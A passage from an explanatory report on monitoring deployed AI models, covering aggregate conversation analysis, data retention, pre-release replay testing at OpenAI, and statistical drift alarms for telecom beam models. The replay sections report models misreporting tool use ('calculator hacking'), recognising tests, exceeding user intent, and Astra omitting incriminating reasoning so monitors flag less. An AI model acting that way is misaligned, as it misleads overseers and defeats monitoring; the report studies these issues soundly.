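When the model acts as an agent, tool logs record its actions, such as opening or deleting files and running commands. These logs are the most factual of the records, but they can be hard to assemble because one task may involve programs on several companies' machines. Rao and colleagues list logging across distributed infrastructure among the challenges of monitoring.

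User reports can describe harm that logs would not show, such as a user losing money by following the model's advice. But someone who believes a false answer has no reason to report it. A service that refuses a chemistry question also rarely learns whether the person asking was a student or someone planning a poisoning, just as a lender rarely learns whether a rejected applicant would have repaid. A low number of complaints is therefore weak evidence that the model is behaving well.

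### Studying conversations in aggregate

Learning how a model behaves across many conversations requires reviewing them, but users may not want a company's staff to do it. Anthropic's *Clio* (2024) describes an alternative, a system that turns raw conversations into general patterns, much as Google Trends does for web searches. Anthropic also used it to find coordinated misuse that was invisible in any single conversation.

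Anthropic now calls the system Anthropic Insights. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) explains that researchers first write a fixed set of questions, such as whether the assistant pushes back on the user. Anthropic's model Claude then answers every question for each conversation in a sample. The system counts the answers to multiple-choice and numerical questions. It groups open-ended answers by similarity, and Claude writes a short description of each group. The system discards any group with too few conversations or accounts. The researchers receive the descriptions and the counts, but never the conversations.

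In the example of the assistant that praises a bad business plan, a sample might include 5,000 conversations about business plans, with Claude finding no pushback in 4,000 of them. If the figure was 3,000 under the previous version, the new version has probably become more agreeable, unless users have started bringing better plans. The count doesn't measure how many of the plans deserved criticism. Because Claude is judging a model from its own family, it may also miss flattery that a person would notice.

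In a 2026 pilot, Anthropic ran the system for research groups at Stanford and Oxford and for METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models. Each study used about 250,000 conversations. METR's sample, from the coding tool Claude Code, covered the periods before and after a model release, which allowed a comparison of the two. Anthropic's staff checked every group description before handing it over. They edited or withheld between 1.8% and 3.3% of the groups, and said they cut descriptions of misuse only where these explained how users had bypassed safeguards.

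The wording of the questions can distort the results. Anthropic warns that Claude will find a problem in every conversation if researchers ask it to name one and don't allow the answer "none". The instructions for describing groups also slightly favour clear descriptions of harmful behaviour, so the descriptions sometimes overstate it. In the Oxford study, Anthropic removed all the results for one question because it strongly suspected that a badly phrased prompt had made them misleading.

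Anthropic also had privacy researchers at Imperial College London try to identify users from the results. They had two weeks and $1,000 of Claude credit, and they failed to identify anyone. They did link one group to a popular open-source project, because the description repeated the project's distinctive wording. This is decent evidence that the published results are safe, but it comes from one team's short test, which did not cover Anthropic's internal use of the system.

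In response, Anthropic plans to raise the minimum number of users per group substantially, which will protect privacy better but hide more of the rare behaviour. A failure that occurs once in 100,000 conversations would appear only two or three times in a sample of 250,000, and the system would very probably discard it. The method therefore suits common problems such as flattery much better than rare and dangerous ones, unless the company first uses another tool to select suspicious conversations.

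Google Research's *A differentially private framework for gaining insights into AI chatbot use* presents Urania, which also groups and summarises conversations but aims to replace testing of this kind with a mathematical guarantee, differential privacy. The results would be nearly the same if any one conversation were missing, so they reveal almost nothing about it. Because the guarantee applies to each conversation separately, it protects a person less if they have had hundreds of similar ones. It also makes rare events harder to detect, since a single alarming conversation must not noticeably change the results.

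OpenAI has published aggregated figures, called Signals, on who uses ChatGPT, where adoption is growing and what people use it for. OpenAI presents Signals as evidence for public decisions about AI. These figures are of limited help to an engineer checking whether last week's version flatters people more than the previous one.

### Keeping conversations or deleting them

The three streams differ mainly in latency in the phone network and in permission in a chatbot service. The model has to process a message to answer it, but the company needs further grounds to store the message for monitoring, and still further grounds to train on it.

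In 2024 Anthropic did not by default train its generative models on users' conversations. For the METR study, it took Claude Code conversations only from consumers who had opted in to having their data used to improve its models. People who opt in may use the tool differently from those who don't, so this sample is also selective. None of the three studies included data from Anthropic's Team, Enterprise or API customers (an API lets a company build the model into its own software), so their results are weak evidence of how the model behaves inside other companies' products.

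OpenAI's *Privacy designed with intelligence* describes Privacy Filter, a model the company built to reduce what other models can learn about individuals. It masks names, phone numbers and email addresses before training, but tries to leave public details such as an official business address. Even after masking, the rest of a message may still identify someone, for instance as the only vet in a small town.

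According to Channel Insider's *OpenAI Challenges Anthropic’s Data Retention Approach With a Privacy-Focused Alternative* (2026), Anthropic requires 30 days of data retention for its most capable models, including Mythos 5 and Fable 5. OpenAI offers zero data retention to eligible API and enterprise customers, but not to people on its Free, Go, Plus or Pro plans. It makes an exception for images that its systems flag as possible child sexual abuse material, which it may keep for review and reporting.

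Under ordinary zero retention, an automated check looks at each exchange separately and the service then deletes it. Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy, described how this could miss someone who asks about weaknesses in a company's software in one conversation and about remote access or what security tools can detect in a later one. Only the combination is suspicious, because an honest administrator could ask each question separately. Deletion also leaves the provider with nothing to examine when a user reports a failure a week later, unless the customer has kept a copy and agrees to share it.

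Anthropic conceded in a risk report that its rule would be "unpopular with customers who have come to expect zero retention", but argued that it needs the data to detect attacks spread over many requests. There are also strong arguments against the rule. Most customers are not attackers, and a month of stored hospital notes or unreleased source code is a tempting target for thieves. Compulsory retention might also drive some customers to models with public weights, whose use the developer cannot monitor. An attacker who knows the rule can also wait five weeks between steps. The safety benefit of keeping data for 30 days therefore depends on how many attackers do not wait that long, and Channel Insider reports no figure from either company.

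In August 2026 OpenAI previewed a compromise called Private Safety Processing. It looks for patterns across related conversations, which stay either on the customer's own infrastructure or in OpenAI's storage under encryption keys that the customer controls. If it detects something suspicious, OpenAI receives a signal indicating the type of activity but does not receive the conversations. OpenAI planned to start rolling it out and publish a technical paper in September.

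The design addresses the main weakness of zero retention because the customer now keeps the earlier conversations. But OpenAI's staff can't read the text that triggered an alarm, so they may be unable to tell an attack from an authorised security test without asking the customer. Asking works if the attacker is one employee or has stolen an account, but it is unreliable if the customer is the attacker, since the customer holds both the keys and the evidence.

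## Training, storage and release into service

In 3GPP's framework, the training function delivers a trained, validated and tested model. Validation and testing both measure a model on data held back from training, but for different purposes.

### Validation and testing

Suppose the developers of the beam model have 100,000 full sweeps. They use 80,000 for training and set aside 10,000 for validation and 10,000 for testing. They train several candidates with different sizes or settings and keep the one that does best on the validation sweeps. They then measure its performance on the test sweeps, which were not used to train or choose it.

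The separate test is necessary because choosing the best score favours lucky candidates. Suppose 20 candidates are each correct on 80% of sweeps, and the developers compare them on 500 sweeps. Chance typically moves each score by about 1.8 percentage points, so the best of the 20 will score about 83% if chance affects each score independently. On new sweeps it would probably score about 80%. Developers who keep adjusting the model until they like the test result are using the test sweeps for validation, and need new sweeps for the test.

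Two sweeps made a second apart in the same street are nearly identical, so a model trained on one will do well on the other without having learned much. Holding back whole streets, or the most recent weeks, for testing gives a better idea of how the model will do somewhere new.

Developers also have to decide what counts as a correct prediction. *On the Combination of AI and Wireless Technologies* (Sun, Cui and colleagues, 2024) reports that more than 90% of the models' picks in 3GPP's simulations were within one decibel of the best beam, even when fewer were the best beam itself. A beam one decibel weaker delivers about 20% less power, which many uses can tolerate. Kontes and colleagues point out that video and text messages need different beam quality, so a model that fails a strict accuracy test may still be good enough for its intended use.

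They also note that a model's owner usually holds all the test data and designs the tests. A common test would have to suit every maker's models on every type of phone. A model adjusted for one area might need another test on the phone after installation.

### What storage has to record

Finding or restoring a version takes more than a stored file of weights. Sun and colleagues describe a phone with three beam models, for speeds of 3, 60 and 120 km/h. A network that manages by functionality can't identify which of the three is running or which one the phone needs. Using the wrong model can reduce performance. For many combinations of speeds in 3GPP's channel-prediction simulations, a model built for one speed lost between 2% and 77% of its performance at another.

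The record for each model version has to include the conditions the model was built for, such as speed, type of site and antenna configuration. It also has to include a unique version number, a digital fingerprint of the file to reveal any alteration, the training data and code, the test results, and the names of any other models the model has to work with. The code that prepares the model's input and the threshold that turns its output into an action have to be recorded too.

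Teams can easily forget the input code when they plan a rollback. In the product-number example from Sculley and colleagues, someone deleted the code that filled in the old numbers. Restoring last year's model would not have helped, because it also relied on those numbers. A team can find such gaps by practising a rollback before it needs one.

Huang and colleagues suggest storing each model with a statistical description of its inputs. The controller would then compare current inputs with these descriptions and retrieve the model with the closest match. The store must hold enough models that neighbouring ones perform about equally well. Otherwise, the closest match may still be a poor one.

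### Applicability reporting

Before a phone uses a stored model, the phone and the network have to establish whether it suits the local conditions. 3GPP sets out the exchange in clause 22.2.3 of its 38.300 standard:

1. The base station may ask what the phone can do.
2. If it asks, the phone lists the AI functionalities it supports, such as beam prediction.
3. The base station may send an inference configuration with an "associated ID". This identifier stands for conditions on the network's side, such as how the operator has aimed its antennas.
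4. The phone checks whether the functionality is applicable. The check covers the associated ID, conditions known only to the phone, and whether the phone has a suitable model.
5. The phone reports the result. For a configuration it can't use, it can also state a preference that the base station release it.
6. If the configuration calls for periodic reports, the phone then activates the applicable functionality by itself. For other kinds of report, the base station sends a short activation command.
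7. If the applicability changes later, the phone can send an update, but it leaves the base station to turn off a functionality already in use.

Suppose the operator sends associated ID 7 in February, then re-aims its antennas in March and starts sending ID 8. The phone's only model was trained on data marked 7, so the phone reports that beam prediction is not applicable and continues with full sweeps until its maker has trained a model on data marked 8. If the base station sends no ID, the standard lets the phone maker decide how the phone checks applicability, so a report of "applicable" might mean little more than that the phone has a model.

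The procedure checks conditions, not the model's accuracy. In the beam example, the new building does not change the operator's antennas, so the ID would probably stay the same. The phone could then keep reporting the model as applicable while half the model's predictions missed, and only the count of hits would reveal the fault. An ID could be more useful when a phone moves from small cells to large ones, because the quality score can then rise even with the wrong model.

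### Models that come in pairs

In the two-part channel-report model, the phone's half is the encoder and the base station's half is the decoder. They have to match because the numbers in the compressed message get their meaning only from training. In one pair, the first number might represent the strength of a signal path from the left, while in another pair that works equally well, the third number might represent it with the sign reversed. The first pair's decoder therefore can't correctly reconstruct a message from the second pair's encoder.

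The two halves of the model have to change together, unless developers train the new half to work with the old one. The storage system has to record which halves match. If one half changes even slightly before the other, the link runs with a mismatched pair until the second one changes.

Training the encoder and decoder together gives the best match, but it is impractical when competing companies make them. According to Huang and colleagues, 3GPP has concentrated on separate training with shared reference material. In one approach, 3GPP would publish a reference encoder and decoder. The phone maker would train its encoder against the fixed reference decoder, and the base station maker would train its decoder against the fixed reference encoder. In the other approach, the companies would exchange a dataset that pairs channel descriptions with their compressed messages. An associated ID would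 confirm that the encoder and decoder came from the same reference.

A company could then improve its half alone as long as the new version still matched the reference. Changing the reference would require both sides to change. Huang and colleagues warn that a standard reference model could also delay the use of newer designs, since 3GPP would have to update it first. Both approaches are under discussion for Release 20, in work scheduled to continue through 2027.

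Faults are also harder to trace in an encoder-decoder pair. When quality falls, the cause may be the encoder, the decoder or a change in the radio environment, and the phone can't check the reconstruction because it doesn't have the decoder.

### Trying a new version on live traffic

In shadow running, the new model receives the same live inputs as the old one, but only the old model's output takes effect. This works well for beam prediction because each full sweep can score both models, though running two models uses more of the phone's battery. It works less well for loans, because the bank gets no repayment record for applicants whom only the new model would have approved. In a chatbot, the user sees only the old model's answer, so shadow running can't show how the conversation would have continued after the new model's answer.

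A staged release gives the new version to a small share of traffic, such as 1%, and widens it to 10%, 50% and then 100% if the measurements remain acceptable. This limits how many people a fault can reach. An A/B test assigns users at random to the old or new version and compares the two groups over the same period. A staged release should also assign users at random, because volunteers may use the product differently from everyone else. Comparing this week's new version with last week's old one has a similar weakness, because usage may differ between the two weeks.

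The first stage has to be large enough to reveal the fault. Suppose 1% of users meet a certain fault each week under the old version, and the team wants to detect a rise to 1.5%. It chooses a two-sided significance level of 5%, which means a 5% chance of a false alarm if the versions are equally good. It also chooses a power of 80%, which means an 80% chance of detecting the rise if it is real. With two equal groups, the number of users needed in each is approximately

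$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,[\,0.01 \times 0.99 + 0.015 \times 0.985\,]}{(0.015-0.01)^2} \approx 7{,}750$$

The values 1.96 and 0.84 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the chosen significance level and power. The team needs about 15,500 users in total, and it would expect about 78 to meet the fault on the old version and 116 on the new one. If it instead gives the new version to 1% of users and compares them with the other 99%, it can estimate the old version's fault rate much more precisely. It then needs only about 3,600 users on the new version, but about 360,000 users altogether.

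Detecting rare faults takes far larger groups, such as about 785,000 users in each group for a rise from 1 to 1.5 affected users in 10,000. If such a fault could kill someone, one confirmed case is reason enough to stop without waiting for a statistically significant difference.

The calculation also holds only if the team compares the groups once, at the end. If it checks ten times at equal intervals and stops at the first significant result, the chance of a false alarm rises from 5% to about 19%. A stricter threshold at each check corrects this. Some teams may prefer the extra false alarms, since pausing a release is usually less damaging than continuing with a harmful one.

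Testing doesn't help if the team measures the wrong thing. An A/B test that counts user approval can favour a more flattering chatbot, as OpenAI found in 2025.

### What makes up a version of a language model service

A release can change a chatbot's behaviour without changing its weights. The provider has to record at least six parts of a version to identify or restore it.

| Part | What it does | Example of a change |
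|---|---|---|
| Weights | Determine how likely the model is to produce each next piece of text | Retraining on recent conversations |
| System prompt | Gives the model standing instructions before the user's first message | A new rule about when to ask for confirmation |
| Sampling settings | Control how the service picks text from the model's probabilities and how much computation it uses | More random choices, or more attempts at each answer |
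| Routing | Selects the model that receives a request | Sending short questions to a smaller model |
| Classifiers | Flag requests or outputs in restricted categories | A lower threshold that blocks more chemistry questions |
| Serving software | Runs the model and connects it to tools | A search tool that returns results in a new format |

According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), GPT-5.5 Pro is the same underlying model as GPT-5.5 with a setting that uses more parallel computation. OpenAI generally treated the safety results for one as good evidence about the other, but tested Pro separately where it judged that the setting could change the risk.

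The system prompt can also control behavior that was previously trained into the weights. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) explains that OpenAI had previously trained the model on one fixed policy for when to ask users for confirmation while operating a computer. For GPT-5.4, the company trained the model to follow a policy in the system message instead, so that the policy could be corrected quickly. But editing a few sentences can now change which actions an agent takes without asking, so those sentences need version numbers and tests as well.

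A model's public name doesn't identify its exact version. The same card compares GPT-5.4 with the latest versions of earlier models and warns that those versions' scores may differ from the ones published at launch. Two users of the same version may also see different behaviour. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI trained Astra so that the company could make it refuse more requests from users flagged as potentially high-risk. An engineer investigating a user's complaint therefore needs to know which settings applied to that user at the time.

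### Replaying production conversations

A provider can test a new version on conversations that users had with the old one. OpenAI researchers described this approach in December 2025, and the company piloted it before releasing GPT-5.4 in March 2026. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) gives the fullest account.

The OpenAI researchers pick user messages at random from recent traffic. They cut off each conversation after the chosen message and have the new model write the next response. An automated audit searches the responses for new kinds of misbehaviour. A separate model then grades them for 20 known kinds, such as disallowed sexual content or lying about the use of a tool. The researchers use the share of responses with each problem to forecast how often it will occur after release. Once the model is in service, they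 grade real conversations the same way and compare the results with the forecasts.

The analysis covered about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026, all from users who allowed OpenAI to use their data to improve its models. The sample left out enterprise and API customers and conversations with file attachments, so the forecasts may not apply to those uses.

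Williams and colleagues compared replay with OpenAI's existing test, a set of difficult prompts that had led earlier models to misbehave. When the real rate of disallowed content changed by a factor of at least 1.5, replay correctly predicted the direction in 12 of 13 cases, and the difficult prompts did so in 7. Across all 27 cases, including those with smaller changes, replay was correct in 20 and the difficult prompts in 16. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5, so a typical forecast for a problem that occurs 10 times in 100,000 responses would be about 7 or 15.

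Replay did less well against the much simpler forecast that each rate would stay the same as under the previous model. For GPT-5.4, replay was closer on 11 of the 20 problems but no better overall on the preregistered measure. It was closer in 8 of the 11 comparisons where the rate changed substantially. These cases are the important ones for a release decision, but nobody can identify them beforehand. The researchers revised their GPT-5.4 forecasts after the model's release but before looking at the results, and they made the forecasts for earlier models retrospectively.

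The largest error concerned "calculator hacking", in which the model uses a web browser as a calculator while presenting this as a search. The forecast for GPT-5.4 was 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. The researchers then had GPT-5.4 replay conversations from its own period in service, so that any remaining error had to come from the test setup. The setup explained most of the largest errors, and without it the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5. Williams and colleagues suspect that the main cause was a difference between the sampling software in the test and in production, which changed how often the model misbehaved even though its weights were the same. They have since fixed this difference.

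Replay has a clear advantage over traditional tests because a model is less likely to recognise it as a test. When Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.2 classify conversations, it labelled 5.4% of real conversations and at least 98.9% of traditional tests as tests. OpenAI reports a figure of 5.1% for replayed conversations. However, in this comparison GPT-5.2 was continuing conversations it had begun itself. In a real pre-release test, an older model would have written the earlier answers, and the new model might notice this.

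*Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) considers a similar difficulty. Its test gives a model a record of misbehaviour, presented as the model's own, and checks whether the model continues the misbehaviour or admits it. A misaligned model would have to distinguish the planted history from its own actions to pass consistently. A model with that ability might also behave better during a replay than in service.

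Replaying an agent's work is harder because the agent may delete files or send messages, so running an unreleased agent on live systems could cause the harm the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues instead used another model to simulate the tools' responses. This simulator had the original record, a copy of the code from that time, examples of past tool responses, and read-only network access. A third model compared real and simulated runs to identify the real ones. It picked the simulated run 11.6% of the time when the simulator had none of these aids and 49.5% when it had all of them, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

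OpenAI later ran Astra on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks in simulation. Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. But OpenAI found that Astra was less likely to include incriminating information in its written reasoning. If the graders relied on that reasoning, some of the drop in flags may be due to misbehaviour becoming harder to see.

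Outside auditors can forecast problems from public conversations, with some loss of accuracy. Forecasts from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024, were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. Even with its own data, OpenAI can't measure problems that occur less than once in 200,000 messages. The replay covers only one response, so it may miss problems that develop over a long conversation, although early experiments with several turns did not noticeably improve the forecasts.

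A bad result does not necessarily stop a release. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 even though the *GPT-5.6 System Card* reports that it was more prone than GPT-5.5 to go beyond the user's intent in coding tasks. For GPT-5.4, OpenAI used replay mainly to look for large deteriorations that would need further investigation. With Astra, OpenAI introduced alignment evaluations that could block even internal use, then restricted the model's use for a period before making it more widely available to staff as a coding agent.

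## Monitoring performance

Monitoring measures how a model performs once people depend on it, which tests and forecasts before release can only estimate. A team has to choose what to measure, find something to compare it with, and decide how large a change calls for action.

### Six kinds of monitoring

In NIST AI 800-4, a March 2026 report, Rao and colleagues sort the monitoring of deployed AI systems into six categories. The examples in this table are illustrative.

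| Category | What it asks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Does the system still work as intended? | Does the beam model still pick good beams? |
| Operational | Does the infrastructure give consistent service? | How often does a chatbot time out? |
| Human factors | Is the system clear to people and of high quality? | Do users notice when an answer is a guess? |
| Security | Is the system safe from attack and misuse? | Is someone trying to extract private data? |
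| Compliance | Does the system follow laws and rules? | Does the hiring program keep the logs the AI Act requires? |
| Large-scale impacts | Does the system promote human flourishing? | Does a loan model shut a whole district out of credit? |

NIST staff started with 23 papers and drafted a set of categories, partly by asking three language models to classify the abstracts. In April and May 2025 they held three online workshops, two small ones for federal agencies and outside experts and a larger one for NIST's AI Consortium. Reviewers then sorted the participants' comments into categories, along with excerpts from the papers, which by then numbered 87. Rao and colleagues report over 250 attendees in total, but their figures for the three workshops (33, 26 and 157) add up to 216.

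The staff found the papers through recommendations, searches and citations, so the results show what these people and papers covered, not how often systems fail. Human factors took up a larger share of the workshop comments than of the literature, while security took up a smaller share. Rao and colleagues suggest that researchers may have neglected human factors.

For functionality, participants worried more about how to monitor than what to monitor. They lacked good labeled data, agreed baselines, and thresholds for how much performance may change before someone has to act. They also had trouble detecting drift, and some said it was unclear what should happen after an alarm. For compliance, the main difficulty was deciding what to monitor.

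Participants also mentioned two ways a measurement can mislead. Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a reliable guide once people try to improve it for its own sake. The streetlight effect is the tendency to look where data are easy to get. For example, a company may judge its customer-service chatbot by the share of conversations that end without a human taking over. That figure is easy to collect, but it would also rise if the chatbot made it harder to reach a human.

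### Checking predictions against the correct answer

Beam prediction has a more direct measure, top-K accuracy. The model ranks the beams, and a prediction counts as a hit if the strongest beam is among the first K. If the model ranks beams 37, 38 and 41 highest and beam 41 is the strongest, the prediction is a miss for K = 1 and a hit for K = 3.

The right K depends on how the base station uses the prediction. If it uses the first beam straight away, only K = 1 describes the service the phone gets. If it has the phone measure the top three beams first, K = 3 is appropriate, and the phone makes at most 19 measurements instead of 64.

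Huang and colleagues describe the metric that 3GPP's study defined for monitoring. It counts how often, over the N most recent monitoring intervals, at least one of the M best measured beams was among the model's top K. The count of hits over 20 checks in the beam example is this metric with N = 20 and M = K = 1. With a higher M, near misses count as hits, which makes sense where several beams are almost equally strong.

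This version uses only the beams that the phone measured. If the phone measures only the model's top three beams to save effort, the best measured beam is always one of those three, so top-3 accuracy is 100% however bad the model is.

A model that predicts the radio channel needs a performance measure that allows for partly correct answers. According to Huang and colleagues, phones typically report on the channel every 40 to 160 milliseconds, and a fast-moving phone's report can be out of date before the next one arrives. A model can instead predict the channel a short time ahead. The phone uses the channel to calculate a precoder, which is a list of complex numbers, one for each base station antenna. Each number sets the strength and phase of the signal sent from that antenna.

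3GPP compares the predicted precoder $\tilde{w}$ with the true precoder $w$ by their squared generalized cosine similarity, or SGCS:

$$\text{SGCS} = \frac{|\tilde{w}^H w|^2}{\|\tilde{w}\|^2\,\|w\|^2}$$

The numerator multiplies matching entries of the two lists, adds the products and squares the magnitude of the sum. The $H$ means that the predicted entries are replaced by their complex conjugates, which makes no difference for real numbers. The denominator is the product of the two lists' squared vector lengths. The result lies between 0 and 1, and doubling every number in a list leaves it unchanged.

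Suppose the true precoder for two antennas is (1, 1) and the model predicts (1, 0.5). The inner product of the two vectors is 1.5, and its square is 2.25. Their squared lengths are 2 and 1.25, which multiply to 2.5, so the SGCS is 2.25/2.5 = 0.9. In the simplest kind of channel, the phone would receive 90% of the power that a perfect precoder would deliver. A prediction of (1, −1) would score 0 even though both numbers have the right size, because the signals from the two antennas would cancel out at the phone.

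The phone gets the ground truth by waiting until the predicted moment and measuring the channel. Release 19 lets the phone report the SGCS to the network, but in coarse steps. In a 2025 discussion at 3GPP, Samsung noted that the report stores each value in 4 bits, which allows 16 levels. If these were evenly spaced between 0 and 1, they would be about 0.07 apart, and a decline from 0.89 to 0.85 would not show up.

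Apple proposed to 3GPP that both absolute and relative SGCS thresholds should trigger management actions. An absolute threshold is a fixed minimum score, while a relative one compares the score with a reference, such as the result of a simpler method under the same conditions. Apple also wanted test equipment to be able to recalculate the phone's scores so that the network could rely on them. Neither proposal was an agreed rule.

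Comparing a model with a simpler reference method helps to show whether a drop in accuracy comes from the model or from the conditions. Huang and colleagues point out that prediction accuracy can fall when the signal weakens relative to the noise, even though the model still describes the channel properly. If someone carries the phone into a basement, the simpler method will probably get worse too, and switching models would not help.

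### How far the score may fall before an alarm

An unchanged model also has good and bad runs, so an alarm has to allow for chance. Take a model that is right 95% of the time, whose operator calculates its accuracy over windows of 200 checked cases. If the cases are independent, the standard deviation of the measured accuracy, its typical movement by chance, is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.95 \times 0.05}{200}} \approx 1.54 \text{ percentage points}$$

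An alarm set three standard deviations below the baseline goes off when measured accuracy drops below about 90.4%. If the model's true accuracy falls to 90%, only 57% of windows trigger the alarm, because the average window is just below the threshold. The chance that two windows in a row fail to trigger it is 18%.

The operator can catch more of these falls by accepting more false alarms or by waiting for more cases. The figures below use the normal approximation.

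| Cases per window | Standard deviations down | Alarm below | False alarms | Windows that catch a fall to 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 2 | 91.9% | 1 window in 44 | 82% |
| 200 | 3 | 90.4% | 1 window in 740 | 57% |
| 800 | 3 | 92.7% | 1 window in 740 | 99% |

The larger window is much better at detecting the fall in performance, but it takes four times as long to fill. The longer wait hardly matters to a service that can check a thousand cases a minute, but a hospital that can check ten a day would need 80 days to fill the window.

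In the beam example, the operator's alarm triggers below 12 hits in 20, a threshold that is also about three standard deviations below the model's usual 17. If the hit rate falls to 50%, about three quarters of all sets of 20 checks trigger the alarm, but if it falls only to 75%, just 4% do. The rule therefore suits an operator who wants to catch severe failures quickly and can tolerate mild ones.

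False alarms are often more frequent in practice than in these calculations. Misses tend to cluster, because a phone that gets a wrong beam at one check is probably still in the same street at the next. The 95% baseline is also uncertain. If the operator estimated it from 500 cases, it would typically be off by about one percentage point by chance. An operator who watches 50 separate measures, each with a false alarm in one window out of 740, can expect a false alarm about every 15 windows.

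A sequential test updates its result after every case, so it doesn't have to wait for a window to fill. One such test is CUSUM, short for cumulative sum. It keeps a running score $S$ that starts at zero and never goes below it:

$$S_t = \max(0,\; S_{t-1} + x_t)$$

For detecting a fall in accuracy from 95% to 90%, $x_t$ is $\ln(0.10/0.05) \approx 0.693$ for a miss and $\ln(0.90/0.95) \approx -0.054$ for a hit. Each value is the logarithm of the ratio between the result's probability at 90% accuracy and its probability at 95%. One miss raises the score about as much as 13 hits lower it. The score tends to fall back towards zero while accuracy stays at 95%, but rises by an average of 0.02 per case at 90%. The alarm goes off when the score passes a chosen threshold.

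With a threshold of 6.9, CUSUM gives roughly one false alarm in 75,000 cases. That is about the same rate as in the middle row of the table, for which an exact calculation gives one false alarm in 375 windows instead of 740. CUSUM detects the fall to 90% after about 300 cases on average. The window rule needs about 375 cases, even if the fall coincides with the start of a window.

CUSUM has a bigger advantage when the failure is severe. If accuracy drops to 50%, its score passes the threshold after about 22 cases, while the window rule can't detect the drop until the current window ends, about 100 cases later on average. Earlier detection could be important where a correction soon loses its value, as it did in Kumar's simulations.

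The test's main weakness is that its designer must choose in advance what size of fall to look for. If accuracy falls by one point to 94%, the score in this example still decreases on average, so the test would very rarely detect the change. A second CUSUM tuned to small falls could detect it, but would need many more cases.

### When the score rises with the wrong model

All of these alarms detect a falling score, but in the channel-compression simulation by Huang and colleagues, the score could rise after the move to large cells even with the wrong model. With illustrative SGCS values, the old model might score 0.70 in the small cells and 0.74 in the large ones, where the right model would score about 10% more, or 0.81. Neither an alarm set at 0.65 nor a CUSUM that detects falls would go off. The simulation shows that this kind of alarm can miss a change, but it covers only one move between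 two standard environments, so it doesn't show how often that will happen, and the 10% is not a forecast for real networks.

The most direct remedy is to run the other model on the same measurements and compare the scores. In its Release 18 draft, 3GPP lists monitoring candidate models as one possible way to keep the conditions of training and use consistent. But Sun and colleagues report that delegates disagreed about this. Supporters wanted to monitor inactive models to find out whether to activate them, while opponents asked why an inactive model should be making predictions at all. Without such predictions, the choice has to rely on what the companies know about each model or on trial and error.

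Huang and colleagues recommend detecting changes in the environment directly, by comparing the statistics of live inputs with those of the training data. They note that 3GPP has so far focused on monitoring the model's output.

### Comparing live inputs with training inputs

This comparison needs no correct answers, so it also works for cases like the three-year loans, where the answers arrive late or never. A common measure is the population stability index, or PSI. It divides the inputs into groups and compares each group's share of the training data, $p_i$, with its share of the live data, $q_i$:

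$$\text{PSI} = \sum_i (q_i - p_i)\,\ln\frac{q_i}{p_i}$$

Suppose that in the beam model's training data, 50% of the examples came from phones indoors, 30% from people on foot and 20% from vehicles. In service, the shares are 30%, 30% and 40%. The index is then

$$(0.3-0.5)\ln\frac{0.3}{0.5} + (0.3-0.3)\ln\frac{0.3}{0.3} + (0.4-0.2)\ln\frac{0.4}{0.2} \approx 0.102 + 0 + 0.139 \approx 0.24$$

The index would be zero if the shares were identical. A common rule of thumb is that values below 0.1 are stable and values above 0.25 indicate a major change, so 0.24 is near the top of the middle range.

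The rule of thumb does not adjust for the number of cases. With ten groups and only 100 live cases, chance alone produces an average PSI of about 0.09. With 10,000 cases, the average is about 0.001. A team that applies the same threshold to a busy service and a quiet one will therefore get many more false alarms from the quiet one.

Engineers must first sort numerical inputs such as signal strength into ranges, and the choice of ranges affects the result. The logarithm is undefined for a group with no live cases, so engineers usually add a tiny amount to each group's share.

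Engineers often calculate the index for one input at a time, which can miss changes in how inputs combine. Each of the 16 signal readings might be strong or weak as often as before, even though readings that used to rise together no longer do. A more complex comparison can detect this, but no comparison of inputs can detect a change that leaves them much as they were, as the new building did in the beam example.

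### Drift that does little harm

A serious objection to input monitoring is that many changes in the inputs do no harm. An alarm about a harmless change wastes the engineers' time, or even leads them to take a good model out of service. The PSI has this problem because its formula includes nothing about the model.

Suppose the beam model is right 90% of the time indoors, 85% on foot and 60% in vehicles. Its overall accuracy is 82.5% with the training shares and 76.5% with the live shares. If the shares had changed in the opposite direction, accuracy would have risen from 76.5% to 82.5%, but the PSI would still be 0.24. If the model were equally accurate in all three groups, the change would not affect its overall accuracy.

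Sun and colleagues summarise simulations, submitted by companies for 3GPP's Release 18 study, of channel-compression models in environments other than the ones they were trained for, such as large cells instead of small ones, or indoors instead of large cells. The loss of performance ranged from 1.69% to 31.6%. An input monitor might reasonably flag any of these changes, but few operators would replace a model over a loss of less than 2%.

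These results only partly support the objection. The companies deliberately simulated changes of environment to test how well models generalise, so the range can't show how common harmless drift is in a working network. Some of the variation probably also comes from differences between the companies' models rather than from the changes of environment.

Input monitoring is still useful if an alarm leads to a closer check rather than an immediate switch. After a PSI alarm, the network could have the phone sweep all 64 beams at every fourth prediction instead of every twentieth. If the hit rate holds, the operator can keep the model and use the new shares as the reference for later comparisons. If it has fallen, the operator can use the extra sweeps for retraining. This approach also limits the effort of collecting correct answers. Rao and colleagues cite a call for monitoring methods that need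 fewer of them.

When correct answers are slow to arrive, a team can estimate the model's current overall accuracy by weighting its old accuracy on each group by that group's new share of the inputs. The 76.5% above was calculated this way. The estimate is reliable only if accuracy within each group has not changed, so it accounts for a change in the mix of inputs but not for a change in which answers are correct.

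### Three faults in serving Claude

A service can also deteriorate when neither the users' requests nor the model's weights have changed. Between August and early September 2025, three faults in Anthropic's infrastructure degraded some of its Claude models' answers. *A postmortem of three recent issues* (Anthropic, 2025) explains in unusual detail what happened and why the company took weeks to find the causes.

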